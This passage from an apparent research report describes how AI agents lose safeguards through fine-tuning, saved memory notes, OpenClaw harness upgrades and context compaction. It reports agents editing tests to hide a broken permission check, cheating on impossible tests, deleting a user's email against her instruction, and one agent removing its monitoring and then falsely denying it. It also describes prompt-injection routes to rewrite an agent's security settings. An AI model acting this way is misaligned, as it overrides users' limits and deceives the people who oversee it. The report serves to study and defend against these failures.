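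Tang and Khanna also hardened a simpler version of the removal by simulating the attack during training. At each step, the procedure makes 16 trial adjustments towards lying, then changes the model so that it stays honest despite them. They merged the result into QwQ's main weights, as a developer would before publishing a model. The hardening still worked after ten examples, with 3.7% of questions flagged, but the model had reverted by 25, with 80.2% flagged. The hardened DeepSeek model, which was tested without merging, reverted more slowly, with 24.3% flagged after 25 examples and 67.0% after 50.

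These counts depend on the attacker's settings as well as on the model. When the attacker tripled the learning rate, ten examples were enough to bring the flagged share on the hardened QwQ model to 72.9%. A claim that a protection "survives ten examples" therefore means little without the training settings.

Ordinary training did far less damage in these tests. After 100 steps on the model's own honest answers to related questions, the simpler removal still held, with 2.2% of questions flagged on QwQ and 5.8% on the DeepSeek model. A model's own honest answers are close to what it would write anyway, so training on them changes the weights little. Hahm and colleagues found losses after harmless training on web and coding examples, but those examples taught new skills, which is also what a company would want when it fine-tunes its mail agent.

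After the hardened removal, the models obeyed harmless formatting rules in the system prompt much less often. Tang and Khanna measured a drop from 94.2% to 70.6% on QwQ and from 82.4% to 45.0% on the DeepSeek model. The simpler removal method caused much of this drop even without hardening. It trained the models to answer as if the pressure in the system prompt were absent, and they also began to ignore legitimate instructions there. If the mail agent's owner had put the rule against outside recipients in the system prompt, this kind of training could make the agent more honest but less likely to obey that rule.

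Tang and Khanna's best removal method largely avoided this side effect, but they have not yet combined it with the hardening. Their example counts also concern lying by chat models, and breaking an agent's resistance to prompt injection could take more or fewer examples.

### Notes that weaken refusals without training

Memory can weaken refusals even when the weights never change, because the model treats its notes as guidance. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent that turns its past attempts into written strategies. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary bug fixing. The researchers then put the strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code.

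With a full memory, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests were neither refused nor completed successfully. The memory came from ordinary use, but the harmful requests simulated a malicious user. The comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so part of the effect might come from the longer prompt and not from the lessons in it.

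Reminding the agent to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and cut harmful success to 13.1%. The reminder is easy to add, but it recovered only a little over a quarter of the lost refusals.

Memories of past success can also lead an agent to act against the interests of the user or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote memories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each recording past actions and the feedback they had received. On average, the tested models followed what had worked before, against those interests, in 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing.

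Those memories were handwritten, but the researchers also ran a smaller simulation in which a customer-service agent gathered its own over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The simulation used only ten test questions, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that an agent could pass a monthly safety test and go wrong the next day because of one bad memory.

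Agents can save tools as well as notes. When eight models wrote tools during harmless tasks and later reused them in riskier ones, an average of 65.5% of runs were unsafe, again without an attacker. In another test, researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of these projects. When instructed to check for safety first, it refused 69.0%.

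### Notes that hid a broken permission check

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed how correct work can lead an agent to write a dangerous note. The agents worked through ten small software repairs in which the code was right and an automatic test was out of date, so the proper repair was to update the test. In the notes they kept as they worked, the agents often recorded that the code was frozen and that the test should change whenever the two disagreed.

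The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where a safeguard in the code was broken and the test correctly detected the fault. In one case, a permission check gave any unknown role an administrator's rights, including the right to delete. In 33 of 60 episodes, agents with their own notes changed the test so that it no longer caught this fault. Agents without memory did so in none of 15 episodes. In 30 of the 33, the new test required that an unknown role be able to delete. If a developer later fixed the permission check, that test would fail and make the fix look like the mistake.

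These 60 episodes pool five Claude models, whose results differed widely across the full set of 50 cases. The table also includes a second experiment, in which users told the agents during minor coding chores to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then faced high-stakes coding tasks where they should have checked with the user before acting.

| Model | Broken safeguards hidden, no memory | With own notes | Acted without checking, no memory | With own notes |
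|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 78.0% | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 82.3% | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 76.8% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 41.2% | 1.3% | 15.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The figures for hidden safeguards are imprecise. Each figure for agents with notes comes from 600 episodes but only six sets of notes, so a single unusual note can shift it a lot. Opus 4.8 hid 8.0% of the faults after five repair sessions, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen, which is hard to explain as a steady effect of experience. Fable 5's rate was low partly because a safety filter ended 39% of the sessions in which it had notes. Without those sessions, its rate was 8.7%.

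Liang and colleagues describe two ways the notes cause harm. The first is that an agent writes a note that is broader than what the user said. For example, a user might say "no need to check with me" only about deleting a scratch file. A note that includes this condition is harmless if the agent follows it exactly. If the note omits the condition, an agent that follows it exactly will not check with the user in any task, which is wrong in every task that differs from the original. The second is that an agent applies an accurate note to a situation the note doesn't cover.

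In the experiments, a model judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction. But some agents also acted without checking when they had raw transcripts, which contain the user's exact words. Agents took unsafe actions in 79.1% of episodes with notes that read as relatively narrow, compared with 86.0% with the broadest notes. An owner therefore can't rely on reading an agent's notes to decide whether they are safe.

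This could easily happen to the mail agent. Suppose its owner says it needn't ask before deleting newsletters, and it records that the owner dislikes confirmation requests. A month later it might send a contract without the approval it would otherwise have sought. A filter for malicious text wouldn't flag the note, since neither the owner's request nor the agent's record of it was malicious.

Newer models were not consistently better at handling such notes. Within the Sonnet and Opus families, the newer model was less likely to act without checking. But the reverse was true on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the ten honest repairs raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 points for Opus 4.8, from 29% to 74%. The effect also appeared outside Claude, in OpenAI's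 GPT-5.6, which hid 36% of the broken safeguards without memory and 96% with its notes.

No attacker took part in these experiments, but the researchers scripted the early sessions and designed the later tasks to fall outside what the notes should cover. The rates therefore don't show how often this happens in real use. Liang and colleagues suggest recording with each memory who granted the permission and on what occasion, and having the agent ask the user before it takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They have not tested either idea. Deleting a harmful note should undo its effect, since the weights never changed, but the agent's owner first has to work out which notes are harmful.

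## Upgrading the software around the model: OpenClaw in 2026

A harness upgrade does not change the model, but it can change the settings that limit the model, such as the one that blocks the mail agent from using the shell. Security hardening lost this way is easier to trace than hardening lost through fine-tuning or saved notes, because an owner can compare the settings before and after the upgrade. If the harness is open source, anyone can also read the code that changed them.

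OpenClaw is a useful case because the project publishes its code, release notes and security advisories. It is self-hosted, so owners run it on their own computers or servers. According to *The Lobster in the Machine*, an introduction from the United Nations University, a single long-running program called the Gateway connects the owner's messaging apps and tools to an external language model. Owners write to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. A configuration file holds the settings, including who may write to the agent and which tools it may use.

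Owners install the upgrades themselves, and there are a lot of them. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. The project then paused for nearly seven weeks before version 2026.8.1, which contained roughly half of all the code contributions it had ever accepted. (Version numbers start with the year and month.)

A new version often expects settings or data in a different form, and a *migration* converts what the old version stored. Version 2026.8.1, for example, moved agents' sessions into a database, and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises owners to back up first. Converting settings relies on assumptions about what the owner meant by the old values, and those assumptions can be wrong.

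### An empty list mistaken for a missing one

One wrong assumption affected Tlon, a messaging service that OpenClaw supports through an extension. An owner can list the people who may use the agent through Tlon. An empty list means nobody may use it this way, while a missing list means the owner hasn't decided yet, so the program can reasonably look for a value elsewhere.

When OpenClaw started, a migration filled in missing Tlon settings from the configuration file. The trouble was that it also treated empty lists as missing. Here is a simplified example with invented names:

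```
Before the owner revokes access:   allowed = [anna, ben]
After the owner revokes access:    allowed = []
After the next restart:            allowed = [anna, ben]
```

The owner had removed both people, but a restart restored their access. The program handled this as a normal startup, so the owner would probably have seen no error.

According to OSV's *Tlon Startup Migration Rehydrates Empty-Array Revocations From File Config* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, versions up to 2026.3.28 had this problem and 2026.3.31 fixed it. OSV gives the flaw (GHSA-3pm9-5j7m-59vc) a low severity score of 2.1 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *Configuration Rehydration via Empty-Array Revocation Handling* gives it a medium score of 6.3. OSV assumes that an attacker needs access to the machine itself, while VulnCheck assumes that someone could exploit the flaw over a network and might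 also read some data. Few owners were at risk, since the flaw restored revoked access only if the owner used Tlon and had revoked that access by emptying a list.

The project had already fixed the same mistake elsewhere in the Tlon code. GitLab's *Tlon settings empty-allowlist reconciliation bypassed intended revocation* (2026) describes how OpenClaw could silently undo an owner's decision to admit nobody. According to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, version 2026.3.22 fixed this and included an automated test for empty lists. The test evidently did not cover the startup migration, which still had the mistake in version 2026.3.28.

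A system *fails open* if it allows an action when something is missing, broken or unclear, and *fails closed* if it refuses the action. The Tlon migration failed open because it resolved an unclear value by granting access. If it had failed closed, it would have admitted nobody until the owner named someone. This would have annoyed some new users, but they would have noticed the problem immediately.

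It also helps to run each migration only once and record that it ran. After that, an empty list can only be a later decision by the owner. OpenClaw now does something similar when it moves data from files into its database. According to its *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, a single repair tool, Doctor, performs all of these migrations and saves a receipt for each.

### A forbidden list that fell behind

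OpenClaw agents can change some of their own settings through a tool called `gateway`. This lets an owner adjust the agent by chatting with it, but an email containing injected instructions could also get the model to change a security setting. OpenClaw therefore checks the changes that the model requests. Until April 2026, it blocked changes to settings on a forbidden list and allowed all others.

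Developers maintained the list of forbidden settings by hand. Whenever a release added a sensitive setting, they had to add it to the list too, or the agent could change it from the first day. GitLab's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), which covers advisory GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc, names several settings that the list had missed, including the sandbox rules, the choice of active plugins, the Gateway's login settings and file restrictions. Version 2026.4.20 fixed these omissions but kept the list.

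A second advisory, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, followed ten days after the first. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the configuration format had grown beyond what the list covered, so the agent could still change settings that affected command execution, credential forwarding, network connections and the operator's policy controls. GitLab's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) scores this flaw 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for the earlier one.

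If the mail agent ran on one of these versions and had access to the `gateway` tool, an injected email might persuade the model to rewrite the settings that block its shell access. The block would then be only as strong as the model's trained resistance to prompt injection. The change would survive a restart, so one successful email could weaken the agent permanently. The advisories describe what could happen and don't report actual attacks.

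Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden changes with a list of permitted ones. The agent can now change only a few settings for its prompts and model, plus the rules for when it responds to a mention in a group chat. OpenClaw rejects every other change, including changes to settings added in future releases.

A permitted list can also become outdated. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* added edits to the default model to the permitted list and began showing users why OpenClaw rejects other edits. *Upgrade Hygiene* (2026), a guide by an OpenClaw operator, describes a similar problem with plugins. If an owner has listed the permitted plugins, OpenClaw blocks all others, including new ones that come with an upgrade.

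Omissions from a permitted list are much easier to discover than gaps in a forbidden list, because they stop something from working and users complain. A gap in a forbidden list breaks nothing, so it can remain until a researcher or an attacker finds it. For settings that a model can change, a permitted list is reasonable even though it will sometimes block legitimate changes.

### Service files that upgrades rewrite

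An always-on agent needs the operating system to start it and to restart it after a crash. On Linux, the instructions for this are usually in a *service file*. Owners can add lines to that file, for example to tell the Gateway where to find its passwords and keys. But OpenClaw generates the file, so an upgrade can overwrite their additions.

The evidence that upgrades do this comes mainly from individual operators. *Upgrade Hygiene* (2026) draws on one operator's use of versions 2026.1.29 to 2026.5.5 on a single Ubuntu setup, and reports that every minor release had rewritten the service file at least once. When the line that loaded the keys disappeared, the Gateway crashed repeatedly at startup. After an overnight upgrade, the agent could be offline until morning. A second operator's *OpenClaw Upgrade Playbook* warns about damaged login profiles. Neither account shows how common these losses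 are. OpenClaw's own documentation, *Doctor*, confirms only that the tool's forced repair mode overwrites customised service files.

The operator could see the crash, but a missing restriction might not cause one. Linux service files can limit which folders a program may write to, and if an upgrade removed that limit, the Gateway would start normally with more access than before. *Upgrade Hygiene* does not report such a case, but the release notes for *openclaw 2026.3.2* describe a similar loss on macOS. When an update reinstalled the service, OpenClaw could fall back to the system's usual file permissions, which let other users of the computer read newly created files. The release fixed this by writing the owner-only permission into the generated service file.

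The Ubuntu operator also lost changes made directly to OpenClaw's compiled code. An owner who had patched a security flaw that way would have to reapply the patch after each upgrade. A running Gateway can also keep old code in memory after an upgrade has replaced the files on disk, so the operator restarts it every time, even if the upgrade seems to have gone well. Without a restart, an owner might believe a security fix is active when the old code is still running.

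The operator handles the lost lines by running upgrades through a script that first copies the service file and configuration. After the upgrade, the script restores the line for the keys if it is missing, reapplies local patches and restarts the Gateway. This works only for additions the operator remembered to put in the script. Linux also lets owners keep additions in a separate override file, which should survive when a program rewrites the main one.

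Large companies lose settings in migrations too. In November 2025, OpenAI split a service into several smaller ones and set a variable incorrectly in one of them. Some of the audit logs that customers rely on then stopped appearing. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of logs, and a separate fault had disrupted its monitoring, so it opened an incident only in February 2026, after customers reported the problem. An agent doing a migration can cause a similar loss. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent migrating a program had removed its monitoring integration to match a reference implementation and then falsely denied it.

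### One invalid field and a rejected configuration

An upgrade can also discard settings when the new version has a stricter configuration format. The clearest example is again one operator's report, about moving from version 2026.4.8 to 2026.4.15. The setting that controlled who could use the agent's elevated tools through Telegram was "true", which meant everyone, but the new version required a list of user IDs.

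The stricter format was sensible, since few owners should give everyone access to powerful tools. But OpenClaw rejected the whole configuration file because of this one field. The operator then saw errors about an invalid API key, although the key was correct. The operator found the real cause only after checking the configuration with OpenClaw's command-line tool.

The danger depends on what the program does after rejecting the file. If it stops, the agent is offline but can do no harm. If it carries on with default settings, the owner's restrictions are gone. It could also load the last configuration that worked, but that copy might lack restrictions the owner added later. OpenClaw has since changed its repair tool so that it tries to migrate the current file, if it can read it, before considering an older copy.

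Failing closed can also tempt owners to remove other protections. After the same upgrade, the operator's agent could no longer run some commands, because OpenClaw had begun to reject a kind of shortcut in the path to its approval records. Turning off the sandbox, which looked like an obvious fix, would have removed the agent's isolation from the rest of the machine without solving the problem, because OpenClaw checks the path separately. Clear error messages therefore help protect the agent, because an owner who knows what went wrong is less likely to switch off something unrelated.

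OpenClaw 2026.3.2 added a command that checks a configuration for invalid settings before the Gateway starts, and it added error messages that name the invalid setting. *Upgrade Hygiene* reports that every minor release had renamed or retired at least one setting, so owners need such checks often.

### Defaults that change during an upgrade

An owner's settings file can survive an upgrade unchanged and still produce different behavior, because the program fills in any settings the file leaves out. In March 2026, version 2026.3.2 changed the default set of tools. According to the release notes, the change applies only to new local installations, which now start with messaging tools and without broad access to coding and system tools. Remote OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Update Survival Guide*, from a vendor's blog, contradicts the release notes and claims that everyone who updated found their tools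 disabled.

The release notes are the better source for what the developers changed, although some owners may have had other problems after updating. If the notes are right, the change had the opposite weakness, making new agents safer but doing nothing for existing ones. Owners might have assumed that the upgrade had restricted their existing agents too.

The same release turned on a feature that passes parts of a conversation to other agents, unless the owner had explicitly disabled it. A later upgrade loosened a more sensitive default. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, if the relevant settings are missing, agents with session tools can now read and search the conversations of other agents on the same Gateway, including transcripts from other users. The project warns owners of shared Gateways to review this access before they upgrade, but an owner who skips the release notes could expose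 private conversations without changing any settings.

Owners can protect themselves by explicitly setting the options they depend on in their configuration files, even where these match the current default. However, any option set this way can later become invalid. For example, version 2026.9.2 retired one display setting, and owners have to remove it from their files even if its value was "false". This is still better than relying on defaults, because an invalid setting usually causes a visible error, while a changed default usually doesn't.

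Version 2026.8.1 let owners choose a permission level for each session, from read-only to full access. Existing sessions without such a level kept their previous permissions, so installing the upgrade did not by itself restrict them. The release also fixed a bug that careful settings could not have prevented. The release notes describe the fix as "Preserve tool restrictions across agent lifecycle transitions". This suggests that an agent could lose limits on its tools when it moved from one stage of its operation to another, perhaps during a restart or a handover, but the entry does not specify which transitions were affected or how often this happened. Another fix stopped OpenClaw from losing unrelated login rules when an owner reconfigured the Gateway.

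### Why waiting is not a solution

An owner who avoids upgrades because of these problems also misses security fixes, including those for the flaws described above. An owner who stayed on 2026.3.28, for example, would have kept both the faulty Tlon migration and the incomplete forbidden list.

In February 2026, researchers found that a malicious website could take control of an OpenClaw agent running on a visitor's computer. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), the project released a fix in less than 24 hours. The researchers published their findings, so attackers could learn about the flaw while some owners were still running the old version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* describes six more flaws that the project had patched by mid-February.

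As a compromise, Remote OpenClaw suggests that owners install security patches within 24 to 48 hours, wait 48 hours before minor updates and a week before major ones, and test each update on a separate copy of the agent first. This advice is sensible, but it depends on security patches being released separately. Version 2026.3.2 combined dozens of security improvements with new features and changed defaults, so owners could not install the security improvements alone.

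A long-term support version, which receives fixes but fewer new features, would help more. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the project's announcement of an outside audit that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. According to ClawBeat, the fixes went into both 2026.8.1 and a long-term support version, 2026.7.33. If the project keeps releasing fixes this way, owners will be able to get them without accepting every new feature.

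Waiting also makes the eventual upgrade harder. Starting with *openclaw 2026.3.28*, the program no longer uses migrations more than two months old to convert settings. At the pace of early 2026, two months meant almost 30 releases. An owner who waits longer may have to convert old settings by hand, with more chances to leave out a restriction. OpenClaw also warns that installing an older version does not undo changes to the configuration or database. To reverse an upgrade, the owner has to restore a backup from before it, along with the matching version of the program.

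Owners who upgrade promptly can still miss a lost protection if they only check that the agent works. Remote OpenClaw's test list covers whether the agent starts, its tools work, its memory loads, scheduled jobs run and the messaging channels connect. A mail agent that had lost the block on its shell would pass all five checks. To notice the loss, the owner would have to try a command the agent should refuse or check the settings against a saved copy, for example by comparing hashes.

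## Context compaction and the deleted inbox

An agent can also lose a protection partway through a task, without an upgrade or new training. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to wait for her approval.

Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began to empty the inbox anyway. She told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

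Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the Meta safety director's entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted a large part of it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

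Yue blamed context compaction. She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes that her much larger real inbox triggered a compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. This is her own reconstruction, and she did not rule out another cause. Before the incident, she had removed every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive. When someone suggested that such a line had caused the inbox deletions, she replied that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out yet.

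Compaction also doesn't explain why her orders to stop had no effect, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model reading a message and obeying it.

### Continuing from a summary

As the agent works, the harness counts the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the history. When the count approaches the model's input limit, the harness has a model summarise the work so far. It then discards the history and gives the agent a fresh prompt containing the summary and an instruction to continue. Most harnesses do this at 90 to 95% of the limit, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

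From then on, the agent has only the information about the session that the new prompt contains. A compaction therefore resembles a redeployment in which the summary is one of the stored parts, except that the owner doesn't see a restart. The chat on her phone may still show the instruction to wait, even though the model can no longer read it.

The summaries are also very short. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. The summaries were about the same length whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so a longer session leaves less room for each instruction.

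The contents of the summary depend partly on the prompt that requests it. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help to continue the task, such as its current state and the next steps. An instruction to hold off deleting doesn't help to finish a task, so a summariser can easily leave it out. OpenClaw uses a more structured prompt called Pi, which has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, but Wang and colleagues found that even this is often not enough to keep them in the summary.

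### Repeating the cleanup in a test inbox

Wang and colleagues gave a similar task to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The mailbox held 460 emails, more than the agent could read before compaction started at 100,000 tokens. The user asked it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Whenever the agent paused, a scripted user told it to keep going but never approved a deletion. The harness compacted the history once, using the Pi prompt.

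In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after the compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions.

The sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with a different wording of "keep going" each time. The zero rate before compaction therefore comes from 20 runs. The true rate after compaction could be well above or below 30%, though it almost certainly rose.

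Most agents that lost the rule did not delete any mail. The rule was missing in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of them (37%). It also deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary had kept the rule, so keeping the rule made deletion much less likely but did not always prevent it.

The harness in this experiment carried out deletions without requiring approval, so the only protection was the model following its instructions. The mail agent's limited credential, which doesn't allow deletion, would have prevented all of these losses.

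### How often summaries keep a rule

The inbox experiment used one model and one rule. To measure the problem more broadly, Wang and colleagues built ConPact, a test suite with 15 rules, such as keeping the user's phone number out of files or giving measurements in metric units. They inserted each rule at the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chats, agents using tools, and web research. After each compaction, a language model judged whether the new context still contained the rule. A human checked 50 verdicts and agreed with all of them.

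| Compaction method | Rules kept, tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (removes less important words) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
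| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The study's headline result is 17%, the average of these 24 figures, but few of the methods are close to it. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt accounts for almost half of the total. That combination kept nearly every rule in research but lost nearly every rule in chat. GPT-5.4-mini did better than the others despite a harder task, since it worked on longer histories of 220,000 tokens.

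The chat histories were the least natural of the three. The researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. But each rule began with the words "For the rest of this session", and the open models also lost at least 80% of the rules in the 100,000-token research histories, which did not have to be joined together.

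Wang and colleagues also tested 126 requirements that people had written in real software issues, using the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. The methods tested on these requirements, which did not include GPT-5.4-mini, each kept at most 28.6% of them.

Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive compaction by keeping the history short, stating the rule late, calling it important or repeating it, though repeating it more than 30 times added little. Explicitly asking in the summary prompt to preserve every lasting constraint also helped. It raised the share of rules that Qwen3-30B kept in chat from 3.3% to 37.6%, though most were still lost.

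### Whether the missing rule causes the violation

A model might break a rule after compaction for some other reason, such as losing track of the task. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each scenario states a rule, adds a stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. In one, the rule forbids emailing anyone outside the company, like the mail agent's rule, and the user then asks the agent to email an outsider. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden result, so no language model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

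Chen's main measure is the difference in violation rate between two versions of the same scenario:

```
difference = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])
```

Here v is the probability that the model M breaks the rule, H is the history containing the rule, C(H) is the compacted history, and r is the forbidden request. The model and the request are the same on both sides, so the difference measures the effect of replacing H with C(H).

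Seven models went through nine scenarios under seven conditions, three times each, which makes 1,323 episodes. The table shows violation rates for three of the conditions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
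| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Stating the rule cut violations from 47% to zero, but compaction brought back almost two-thirds of them. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests this is because the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule, but each model's figure comes from only 27 runs, so the difference could be chance.

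The increase was 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit, and 62 points for the ban on outside email. It was only 6 points for requests that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, because refusals learned in training survive compaction and the model has no such training for the owner's rules.

To find out whether the missing rule was responsible, Chen compared compacted histories that still contained the rule with those that had lost it. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it remained and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. A language model judged which rules remained, though not entirely reliably. In a recheck with three other judges, pairs of judges agreed on only 62% to 83% of cases, and one judge called every rule lost. A majority vote still gave almost the same split.

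This comparison alone doesn't settle the cause, because a summary that keeps the rule might also be better in other ways. Chen therefore edited summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the rule was removed from the summary, and in none when it was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the session wasn't the cause.

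Chen then had one model write the summary and another continue the work, to see which model mattered more. Each percentage below is a violation rate from 15 runs.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

When GLM wrote the summary, all three agents mostly behaved well. When DeepSeek wrote it, GLM broke the rule in more than half of its runs, although it had looked immune in the main test. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the agent doesn't. The summariser does drive it and matters more than the agent, but the agent also has an effect. Violations after a DeepSeek summary ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model continued. Owners may not know which model their harness uses to summarise. If an upgrade switched to a cheaper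 summariser, the agent could start losing rules while its main model stayed the same.

The third test varied where the rule came from. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not compact. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. The system message result is unsurprising, since the rule never left the prompt, but it confirms that models keep obeying a rule after compaction if they can still read it. The memory figure applies only where the harness treats a memory entry as part of the history. Claude Code should do better because it rereads its saved memory from disk.

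### When the model can see the rule and breaks it anyway

In Chen's experiment, there were no violations in the 90 episodes where the rule survived. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just repeated the rule. The true difference may be smaller, because Chen's result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%, and the rate was 1% when Chen identified surviving rules with a keyword search instead of a judge. Several differences between the experiments could explain the remaining gap.

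Chen's agents made one decision about one forbidden request, whereas the inbox agent kept working, sometimes through another 100,000 tokens of email. Any deletion during that time counted as a failure. Small risks add up over a long session. If an agent had a 0.3% chance of a wrong deletion at each of 50 decisions, it would fail in about 14% of sessions.

The repeated rule also moved further back in the history as the session went on. Wang and colleagues found that distance alone makes gpt-oss-120b, the model in their inbox experiment, less likely to follow a rule. In ConPact, they asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which followed the rule. Without the rule, it chose that answer about half the time. With the rule at the start of a full history of 100,000 tokens, it chose that answer only 59% to 71% of the time. With the rule directly before the question, it did so more than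 93% of the time.

The rules also differed. A ban on outside email leaves little to interpret, but the inbox rule allowed deletion once the user approved, and the user kept saying "keep going". In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, deleting eight emails.

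Finally, the repeated rule could conflict with the summary. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads this summary and then a reminder not to act has to decide which to follow. In the cases where Chen found that the rule survived, it was part of the compacted history.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, and the two studies used different models, so their results don't show how much each factor contributed. The number of decisions and the ambiguous "keep going" seem to matter most in real use, because long sessions and casual encouragement are both normal.

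### Many compactions and real sessions

A long task can involve dozens of compactions, and later summaries build on earlier ones. In ConstraintRot, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues studied this on much longer tasks in October 2026, using the OpenCode coding harness. The agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch without copying the original, using the internet, or submitting anything derived from the original. These three rules against cheating appeared only in the first message.

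On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the 10th and 2.65 after the 30th, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Once a summary omits a rule, the next one has nothing to copy it from, so losses tend to accumulate.

Part of this rise may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. The GPT models also compacted far more often. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run and Opus about 5, so the later points on the curve come mostly from the models that lost more rules per summary.

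The agents' scores on these tasks barely reflected the damage from compaction. For Opus and GPT-5.4, forcing compaction earlier made no measurable difference to the scores. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can reread its code from disk but can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation.

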